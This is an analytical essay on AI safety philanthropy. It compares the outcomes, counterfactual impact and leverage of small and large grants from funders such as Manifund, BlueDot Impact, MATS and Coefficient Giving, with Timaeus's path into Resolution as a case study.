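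The organisers gave examples of very small grants that they thought could matter. One had paid $200 towards ten maths lessons, which helped the student build evidence for a further grant. Another $100 had bought a device for somebody in a poorer country who wanted to study. The organisers didn't want to put $2,000 into a project that still lacked the other $6,000 it needed, or to add an eleventh person to a programme of ten. They generally wanted a grant to provide at least a quarter of a project's money or make a qualitative difference. This is a sensible test for any microgrant, and it would exclude many of the small contributions that Manifund's regrantors make to large projects.

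Manifund has criticised its own larger grants more than its smaller ones. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson picks three AI safety regrants he likes, of $9,000, $37,000 and $143,200, and three he thinks didn't suit the programme, of $100,000, $200,000 and $250,000. He argues that regranting works best when experts give smaller amounts to many projects. Chen adds that the poor fits were mostly large grants to established organisations from a single, very busy regrantor.

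However, the six grants are hand-picked, and Richardson judged them partly by whether the money went to new projects that other funders might miss. By that standard, a large grant to an established group is likely to do badly, whatever it achieves. Chen stresses that he is not calling the three grants bad. Those grants also have drawbacks unrelated to size. The $200,000 grant paid for a confidential AI benchmark that Richardson feared might speed up AI development, and the $250,000 grant went to a project at the regrantor's own organisation.

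The $100,000 grant went to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced managers. If he is right, more money alone would have achieved little. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, still supports it. He says SaferAI is one of very few such groups to have had any influence in the European Union, and that it can't accept Open Philanthropy's money. A large grant to an organisation with so few other funding options could have a lot of counterfactual impact.

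Manifund's review of 2023 comes closer to comparing small and large grants within one programme. The programme had five regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each and 11 with about $50,000 each. If they spent everything, the large-budget group contributed an average of about $93,000 to each of the 15 grants it supported, and the small-budget group about $10,000 to each of 41. Manifund rated the large-budget group seven out of ten and the small-budget group eight.

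The regrantors with large budgets were well-known experts with little time. Several left their decisions until the last weeks of the year, and so many recommendations arrived at once that Manifund had to turn down two grants it would otherwise have approved. The exception was Evan Hubinger, who made nine grants. The lower score is therefore due to busy regrantors at least as much as to large grants, and a one-point difference in a funder's rating of itself is very weak evidence about either.

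Joel Becker, one of the regrantors with a $50,000 budget, made eight grants averaging about $6,400. He had expected to find good projects through his wide professional network, but only one of the eight came from asking people for recommendations. One of his explanations is that the budget was too small, because people who know someone brilliant who should start an organisation won't recommend them to a regrantor who can offer only part of $50,000. He also expects each regrantor's returns to diminish quickly, because their first few grants go to the best projects they already know about.

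Becker still stands by most of his decisions. He points out that his peers often agreed with him and that most of the projects later received significant funding from others. But neither fact shows what the projects achieved, and other funders may have supported them partly because he did.

BlueDot Impact is more positive about very small grants. It counts some grants for things other than computing among its highest-impact bets, and now sees the programme as a way to back talented people. It gives no outcome data to support this. BlueDot invited some people to apply for money for work they were already doing. That probably gives these grants a high success rate, but their counterfactual impact depends on how much faster or better the money made the work.

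BlueDot may soon have better evidence than anybody else. Its programme has grown to 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*. The maximum grant is now $20,000. Grantees must send a short report within 60 days of finishing, so a reviewer could assess over a thousand small grants without searching the internet for each one.

### Fast Grants and the missing reviews of large grants

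Fast Grants, a Covid research programme, asked its recipients what they would have done without the money. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020 to make decisions within 48 hours. It made over 260 grants from a fund of more than $50 million. The grants averaged about $190,000, so they were not small. Twenty reviewers, each working perhaps 20 to 40 hours, handled more than 6,000 applications.

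In a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the founders report that 64% of respondents said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it sped up their work by a few months. About 80 recipients responded, according to *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), which puts the first figure at 67%. Since roughly 180 recipients didn't respond, the share among all recipients could be anywhere from about 20% to 89%.

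The founders are cautious about the 64% figure. They think most of the scientists could quite possibly have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that the programme sped up some important work by perhaps six months. They also say that many of the grants don't seem to have led to useful discoveries, but they don't say how many. The philosopher Shahar Avin pointed out that the survey doesn't show whether the projects produced results as good as those from ordinary grants.

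Large AI safety grants don't seem to have had even this much public scrutiny. Nobody appears to have published a review that goes through a whole set of them and reports how each turned out. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund as a grantmaker and recommended it. Its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) lists the fund's high-quality applicants as one of the reasons. The quality of applicants is a reason to expect good results, but it doesn't show how the grants turned out.

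The closest thing to such a review from a large funder is a check on its staff's forecasts. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving often write down predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that 382 of these predictions had come true, 361 had not, and staff had marked another 115 as not assessed. The share that came true isn't a success rate for the grants, because staff also recorded predictions about outcomes they thought unlikely.

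The predictions were only slightly better than guesswork, with an average score of 0.217 on a scale where zero is perfect and saying "50%" every time scores 0.25. Staff were fairly good at judging how uncertain they were, but poor at telling which events would happen. Prieto suggests that this is partly because they spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. If grantmakers can't easily tell in advance which grants will meet their goals, that is an argument for staged funding.

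The predictions can't show whether large grants do better than small ones. They cover all the funder's causes, the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and Prieto doesn't break the results down by grant size. Meeting a goal such as hiring two analysts is also weak evidence of impact.

At least six of Sempere's 23 small grants disappointed, but there is no equivalent figure for large AI safety grants, so small grants may look worse only because their failures have been counted.

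Applying Sempere's method to large grants wouldn't solve this problem, because his labels would favour them. Suppose each $50,000 project has a 50% chance of producing something useful. If ten projects have separate grants, about five grants will fail. If one organisation receives $500,000 for all ten, it has a 99.9% chance of producing something useful, and a reviewer might well call the grant a success. Both plans cost the same and achieve the same on average.

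### What a fair review would record

A fair review would compare equal sums. A reviewer could choose small grants at random until they added up to $100,000, then compare them with one randomly chosen $100,000 grant for similar work in the same year. Judges would decide which $100,000 had done more good, counting the failures on both sides. If the small grants were better in 70% of comparisons, it would take about 47 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that this wasn't luck, and BlueDot's $4.3 million would be enough for 43.

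For each grant, the review should record the project's total funding from all sources, whether the grant was the project's first, and the applicant's previous work, since the judges could mistake the effect of any of these for the effect of grant size. It should also record the hours the funder and the applicants spent.

A funder could estimate counterfactual impact by asking applicants what they would do if it turned them down, and later checking what the rejected ones did. ACX Grants rejected 612 applications in 2025. Some rejected projects go ahead anyway, as the *Base Rate Times* did, and following up the 50 applications that came closest to getting a grant would give some idea of how many.

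The forecasting judges had to value unfinished projects after six months, which favours work that shows quick results. One of Alexander's grantees from 2021 was still testing a deworming drug on patients more than three years later. Reviewing every grant after one year and again after three would be fairer to slow projects and would show which early successes had lasted.

Grantees may not want to take part if a bad result could embarrass them. Sempere shared his notes on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but published only the totals and two examples, because he thought a public judgement might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. A funder could similarly protect its grantees by publishing only the totals for each range of grant sizes, along with the number of people who never replied.

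## What small first grants led to: later funding, careers and earlier starts

A review done when a project ends will miss the grant's largest effect if the recipient later raises far more money or founds an organisation. Manifund's main example is Timaeus, the research group that merged into Resolution in June 2026. Manifund calculates that if charities sold shares, the $143,000 its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023 would have grown to $7.6 million.

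### The Timaeus calculation

In August 2023, four regrantors paid for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside an AI model during training. Later that year, Jaan Tallinn gave Timaeus $426,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) and $29,400 through a related programme, Lightspeed Grants. Manifund puts the year's total at $599,700.

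Resolution received $160 million in 2026. Manifund credits 20% of that, $32 million, to Timaeus. This is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so Manifund multiplies its own $143,000 contribution by 53 and gets $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all its regranting to date.

The method treats each year's donations as one funding round in which an organisation sells the same share of itself. If Timaeus had sold 20% of its shares for $0.6 million in 2023, the whole organisation would have been worth $3 million. Selling 20% for $32 million in 2026 would value it at $160 million, 53 times as much. But each round creates new shares, which shrinks the fraction earlier investors own. After three more rounds of 20%, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first investors would keep about half of their original fraction (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 51%). Their stake would be worth 27 times what they paid,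 and Manifund's part of it would be worth $3.9 million, less than Manifund has spent on regranting.

The 20% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Credit given to Timaeus | Amount | Multiple | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $160 million | $8 million | 13 | $1.9 million |
| 20% of the guaranteed $108 million | $21.6 million | 36 | $5.2 million |
| 20% of $160 million | $32 million | 53 | $7.6 million |
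| 50% of $160 million | $80 million | 133 | $19.1 million |

Manifund considers 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus (four of the seven founders Resolution names). But as Manifund acknowledges, Coefficient may have given so much mainly because of Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. It would be better to base the share on how much less Coefficient would have given Irving's team on its own, though nobody outside Coefficient is in a good position to estimate that.

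Whatever the right share, every donor from 2023 gets the same multiple. Tallinn's $455,400 would have grown to $24 million, and a $50 donation to about $2,700. The multiple of 53 therefore measures how early the money came, and isn't evidence that small grants do better than large ones. Manifund likewise concludes that the timing of a donation can matter much more than who receives it. The multiple also rises if a project raises less in its first year, so an organisation that nearly ran out of money would look like a better investment.

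By this method, Coefficient's two 2025 grants to Timaeus, for $2 million and $1.5 million, would have grown as much as ninefold in about a year, because Coefficient itself then gave Resolution $160 million. A funder can therefore raise the measured return on its past grants just by giving the same people more.

### What the later money shows

Unlike an investor's shares, which are valuable because other people will pay for them, a charity's later funding is money it will spend, so it is a cost as well as a sign of promise. Resolution's multiple will still be 53 even if its research fails completely.

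Coefficient would presumably have spent most of the $160 million on other AI safety work. Suppose Resolution uses the money 10% better than Coefficient's next-best option, and there was a 10% chance Timaeus would never have started without the regrantors. The $32 million credited to Timaeus then represents an expected gain of $320,000, a little over twice what the regrantors gave. The grant would still be a good one, even before counting the research Timaeus did in its first three years. But if Resolution is worse than the alternatives, the gain becomes a loss.

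A 10% chance may be too high, because when Timaeus's founders applied to Manifund, they had already sent similar requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which later funded them. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) writes that they would probably have received that money without Manifund's grant. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, says the grant let them "start months earlier than we otherwise would have".

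In reply, Manifund cites AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If three months matter that much, helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. This argument works if the project's later work also happens sooner. Timaeus's first papers probably did come out sooner. But Resolution says it started when it did because AI models had become good enough to contribute to theoretical research, so it might have begun in June 2026 even if Timaeus had started a few months later.

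Manifund also argues that its regrantors' public endorsements helped Timaeus raise money, and Hoogland is "pretty sure" that they played a significant role in the later grants. This may be true, but it wouldn't show that the grant improved the research, because winning one award can lead to others even when the work is no better.

The most obvious objection is that Manifund picked Timaeus after the fact, while raising money for its next programme. Manifund replies that giving is hits-based, so a few successes can prove a programme's value (Manifund, 2026). This is partly right, because comparing one grant's return with the budget for all 331 grants accounts for failures by treating the other 330 as worthless. But a return that depends on one grant is a poor guide to the next programme, which could easily have no such grant.

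### Other early grants

Manifund's list of its best grants also includes several much smaller ones. Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past grants, and included six of Claude's top eight in the list. The table also includes a review of AI safety research that Richardson praises.

| Recipient | Regrant | Stage | What followed | Kind of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | First funding | Grants from four other sources | Money |
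| Robert Long | $7,200 | A year before he founded Eleos AI | Over $2 million for Eleos | Work |
| Review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Second edition | $17,000 from others | Money |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | After six months of independent research | A post at the AI Security Institute | Careers |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | First outside funding | Five full-time staff | Work |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | First research funding | Merger into Resolution | Earlier start |
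| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Research project | A widely used dataset | None shown |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | After $2 million from others | About 40 staff and private investment | Money |

Robert Long's grant is the best case for making grants of a few thousand dollars. Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was about to start applying for jobs when Joel Becker paid him $7,200 to do research for five weeks instead. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million, about 280 times the grant, and carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI developer had commissioned for its own leading models. However, much of the money came from funders such as Longview and Macroscopic, which already supported AI safety, so it may have brought little new money to the field. The grant's effect on Long's work is more convincing, because five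 weeks of pay changed what a well-qualified person did next. He might still have founded Eleos after taking a job, though perhaps later.

Neuronpedia received its $2,500 grant to build a game about AI safety. It later became a set of tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of AI models. The grant therefore didn't pay for the work that succeeded. This supports the view that funders should back people more than plans, but it also makes it harder to credit the grant for the later success. Four other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, have since supported the project.

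Joseph Bloom had already been doing independent research for six months when he got his $25,000 regrant, so it didn't bring him into the field. It paid for another six months, during which he released a popular software library. A private donor, Dylan Mavrides, also gave $25,000 towards the project in July 2023, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Lightspeed awarded it another $52,000 that year. Since other funders were willing to pay, the regrant probably mattered most for its speed. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute. The British government pays for that work, so private AI safety funders don't have to.

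ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was running part-time on $35,000 a year. A $38,000 grant, paid over about a year, let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less consulting. ChinaTalk had 26,000 subscribers when it received the grant and, according to Richardson, 51,000 by early 2025. It might have grown anyway, but other donors probably wouldn't have funded it at the time. Becker argued that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise or feared the politics. Emergent Ventures, one of ChinaTalk's later funders, supports projects in many fields, so its money is more likely to be new to AI safety than a grant from Longview.

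Follow-on funding can also arrive without achieving much. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his review of AI safety research. Two regrantors gave $9,000, and others then gave nearly twice as much: $5,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had seen a post about the project, and $12,000 from other donors. Leech published the review, but not the polished version for policymakers that the higher sum was meant to cover, because Open Philanthropy chose not to fund it. The extra money made little difference to that year's review, and what was left over went towards the next year's edition.

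The two largest grants are less typical of regranting. The WMDP benchmark is a set of 3,600 questions for testing whether an AI model still has dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. At $190,000, it cost about $53 per question, so $5,000 would have paid for fewer than a hundred questions. The dataset is valuable whether or not it led to later funding.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, already had $2 million when the regrantors gave it $335,000. Manifund finds this grant less exciting than the others for that reason. It estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo's new company raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Those investors may never have given to an AI safety charity otherwise. If so, the largest and latest grant on the list helped an organisation that brought in more new money than any that received the small grants,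 although investors also expect to make money.

The smallest grants on the list mostly came earliest, so size and stage are hard to separate here too. Timaeus is the main exception, because its first grant was large. The regrantors gave it $143,000 for six months, or about $24,000 a month. At that rate, $5,000 would have paid for about six days of the project. Manifund uses this grant to justify its whole programme, but it was small only in comparison with Resolution's.

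### A complete list from one month

Manifund's July 2023 announcement is a less selective test because it listed the month's grants before anyone knew how they would turn out. Eight were for AI safety, and four of those (Apollo, Timaeus, Bloom and Neuronpedia) are now among Manifund's best grants. The other four, which may also have been useful, paid for a paper on how AI could disempower people, a project on steering AI models, a series of hackathons and a paper on the difficulty of alignment.

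Three of the five grants above $10,000 became hits, compared with one of the three at $10,000 or less. Eight grants are far too few to show a difference. Large grants are also more likely to appear on a list of hits because they can pay for a visible organisation, and regrantors gave the most to the people they were already most confident in.

The same announcement lists three AI safety projects that were still looking for money. Two of the applicants soon received grants from other funders. Lightspeed gave Lucy Farnik $60,000 for interpretability research, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $49,000 to the Rethink Priorities team that had proposed one of the other projects. These grants may not have covered the projects listed, and Manifund may also have funded the applicants later. But if people without a regrant also raised tens of thousands of dollars within months, the later income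 of those who had one can't all be leverage.

Several organisations can also take credit for the same success. MATS is a research fellowship that places newcomers with experienced mentors. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, lists Apollo and Timaeus among MATS's achievements, and quotes a testimonial in which Apollo's chief executive says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If MATS, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each claimed credit for Timaeus's $32 million share of Resolution's $160 million, their claims would total $96 million.

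Even among the regrantors, it is unclear whose contribution to Timaeus prompted the others. According to the 2023 announcement, Rachel Weinberg offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Evan Hubinger gave in response. In a later account, however, Manifund says Hubinger gave first and his endorsement persuaded Weinberg and Kidd to join in.

### When large grants attract or replace other donors

A large funder can bring in others by paying enough to guarantee that a programme goes ahead. The British government's Alignment Project attracted partners including Microsoft, the Australian government and several philanthropic funders. A few thousand pounds from a private donor could hardly have persuaded them to join. According to UK AISI, the partners' contributions brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's money may be new to independent alignment research,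 unless the company would have funded similar work anyway.

Resolution hopes for something similar on a larger scale. Its initial goal was $100–150 million, and it wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if its first projects succeed. It expects this to be easier for one large organisation than for several small ones. If it raised $1.6 billion from new donors, that would be ten dollars for every dollar of Coefficient's grant, but Coefficient is its only funder so far.

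Grants can also replace money that another donor would have given. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund subtracted its early "speculation grants" from its final awards. Lightcone Infrastructure got $250,000 early, and evaluators later recommended $410,000, so it received another $160,000. The early grant sped up Lightcone's funding without increasing the total. The Topos Institute got $70,000 early but a final recommendation of $4,000, so the early funder added $66,000 that the evaluators would not have given.

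Money from outside the fund may have a similar effect, because its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do. In October 2023, Timaeus announced that it had the Manifund grant and could use another $500,000. Tallinn gave it $455,400, close to that amount. Without Manifund's money, Timaeus might have asked him for $640,000 and received more than it did. In that case, part of the regrant saved Tallinn money instead of adding to Timaeus's budget.

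Displacement reduces an outside donor's impact most when much better uses for the money are available. Coefficient Giving says it can usually recommend to other donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal (last-dollar) AI safety spending of Good Ventures, its main donor's foundation. Coefficient wants to attract these donors, so it has some incentive to be optimistic. If its figures are right, $100,000 given to one of those projects does as much good as $200,000–500,000 of Good Ventures' marginal spending. Giving the $100,000 to a project that Good Ventures would have funded anyway only frees $100,000 of the foundation's money for marginal spending.

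Small grants seem less likely to displace a large funder's money. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to Manifund (2025). Manifund encourages regrantors to look for people that large funders haven't heard of, and would rather see Hubinger support his own students from MATS than MATS itself. But small funders can still displace one another's money, as the competition to fund Bloom suggests.

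### Funders who wait for one another

Donors who worry about displacement may all hold back. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) describes the result, in which foundations ask for innovation but refuse to be the first to fund a new project, and organisations can't build a track record until somebody funds them.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of *n* funders values a project at *b*, and any one of them can pay its cost, *c*. A funder that pays gains *b* − *c*, while one that waits gains *b* if somebody else pays. If *q* is the chance that any given funder waits, paying and waiting are equally attractive when

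*q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*

If each of *n* funders declines to pay with probability *q*, the chance that nobody pays is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For a project worth twice its cost to each funder, that chance is 25% with two funders and 42% with five, because each funder has more reason to expect somebody else to pay. If the project is worth 20 times its cost, the chance with five funders is only about 2%. A low price therefore protects a project from this problem only if the project is worth far more than it costs. The model assumes that funders can't talk to each other, so it exaggerates the problem for those who do.

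There is some sign that small funders in AI safety avoid projects they expect a larger funder to support. A commenter on the Timaeus post by Manifund (2026) recalls reading that evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund are less likely to support a project if they think Coefficient will. The commenter suggests that the larger funder should repay the smaller one, much as Lightcone Commons repays early grants. If a small funder gives $50,000 and Coefficient later gives $500,000, Coefficient would send $50,000 of that back to the small funder. Small funders would then look for projects that Coefficient is likely to support.

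Repayment would make sense if small funders decide faster than large ones and spend their money at least as well. The project would get $500,000 in total instead of $550,000, but it could start months earlier. The scheme would do little for projects that no large funder will ever want to support, and these may be where a small donor has the most counterfactual impact. Small funders might neglect such projects because those grants would never be repaid.

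A single dominant funder has no other funder to wait for, but an applicant it rejects may have nowhere else to go. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient's position in some fields to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The comparison fits AI safety less well because the field has several other funders, though none comes close to Coefficient's budget.

### Grants for changing career

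Career-transition grants are meant to bring people into AI safety, and BlueDot has now awarded more money through these large grants than through all its small ones. BlueDot's *Grants* lists $5.3 million in 84 career-transition grants, an average of $63,000, and $4.3 million in rapid grants. One career-transition grant costs about as much as 20 rapid grants.

BlueDot's career grants range from $20,000 to $200,000 and pay for a period of full-time work. Recipients report on their progress every week and return any unused money if they find a full-time job. *Career Transition Grants* asks applicants what the money would change, such as when they start or how ambitious their plan is, but they don't have to show that they couldn't change career without it. BlueDot hasn't published any results for these grants, but keeping the applicants' answers would help it estimate counterfactual impact later.

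Training programmes have better data. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, followed up 101 people from three camps. Twenty-one of them first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work from the camp project. Eight of those 21 (7.9% of the 101) had no previous research experience in AI or a related field, and Arb counted them as having plausibly changed career because of the camp.

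They settled on an estimate that 5–10% of participants become new researchers. With about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000–300,000 a year, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. They get their central range of $12,000–30,000 by pairing the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one, which assumes that spending more improves the results.

The survey figures imply a much higher cost of $37,500–187,500 per new researcher. Only 24 former participants replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal, which is 1.6% of all 249 participants if nobody else changed career because of it. This cost estimate is probably too high, because some of the people who didn't reply must also have benefited. But people who join such a camp are already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have become researchers without it.

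Each place at the camp costs between $600 and $3,000, about as much as a microgrant. To match the camp's central estimate of the cost per additional researcher, between 17% and 42% of people given $5,000 grants would have to become researchers because of the grant. BlueDot's $63,000 career grants couldn't match it even if every recipient did. But their recipients are supposed to be much closer to a full-time career, and a programme for beginners is worth more if somebody pays for the next stage.

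MATS works with people further along than the camp's participants. Kidd reports that each additional fellow costs $40,800 and that 80% of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety. These figures imply a cost of $51,000 per person working in the field. If half of them would have worked in AI safety anyway, the cost per person added to the field is $102,000.

MATS doesn't know what that fraction is, but in its survey of former fellows, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme, while 24% said it had come out at least a month sooner. "Possibly" is a weak word, and people may want to be generous to a programme that helped them. In a 2025 survey analysed by MATS (2026), former fellows most often credited the programme with improving their research skills (32 people), CVs (30) and professional connections (24), all of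 which a cash grant alone would improve less.

Recruiting a new researcher can bring money into the field or use it up, depending on who pays their salary. Arb's researchers estimate from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that supporting an AI safety researcher costs $80,000 a year, or $400,000 over five years. If a university or government pays, $30,000 spent on training has brought that much outside money into the field. If AI safety funders pay, which isn't rare, the training has added to their costs instead. According to MATS, five months after one group of its fellows finished, a third were doing independent research, which often depends on grants, and 17% had not found work.

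### Measuring leverage by grant size

To compare the leverage of small and large grants, funders would need records of every first grant made in one year, the same records that a fair review of results would need. They should also note which other funders were considering each project. Those notes would have shown immediately that Timaeus had two other applications pending.

Later income should be listed by source, because money from Apollo's investors and money from Coefficient mean different things for the field. Applicants should also state in their applications when they would start without the grant, because gratitude may change how they remember this three years later.

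Comparisons of later funding should cover the same length of time for everyone. In the 2025 MATS survey, nine of the ten respondents whose latest cohort was the fourth had received later funding, compared with three of the fifteen whose latest was the eighth. The fourth-cohort group had had more time to raise money, and the groups also differed in other ways.

MATS could already measure its effect on careers by comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, roughly 120 were offered places and another 63 were put on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so many people on the waiting list were probably about as promising as those who got in. If 60% of the waiting-list applicants who don't get a place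 end up working in AI safety, compared with 80% of fellows, following both groups would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anyone who later gets in from the waiting list would need to be counted separately.

Later funding would be harder to compare than careers, because one success can outweigh everything else. If one in 200 first grants of either size led to something on the scale of Resolution, a year with 100 small first grants and 100 large ones would have a 37% chance of producing no such success. A single success would be equally likely to come from either group, and would make that group appear to have far more leverage. Funders would have to combine many years of records and report the totals both with and without the largest success.
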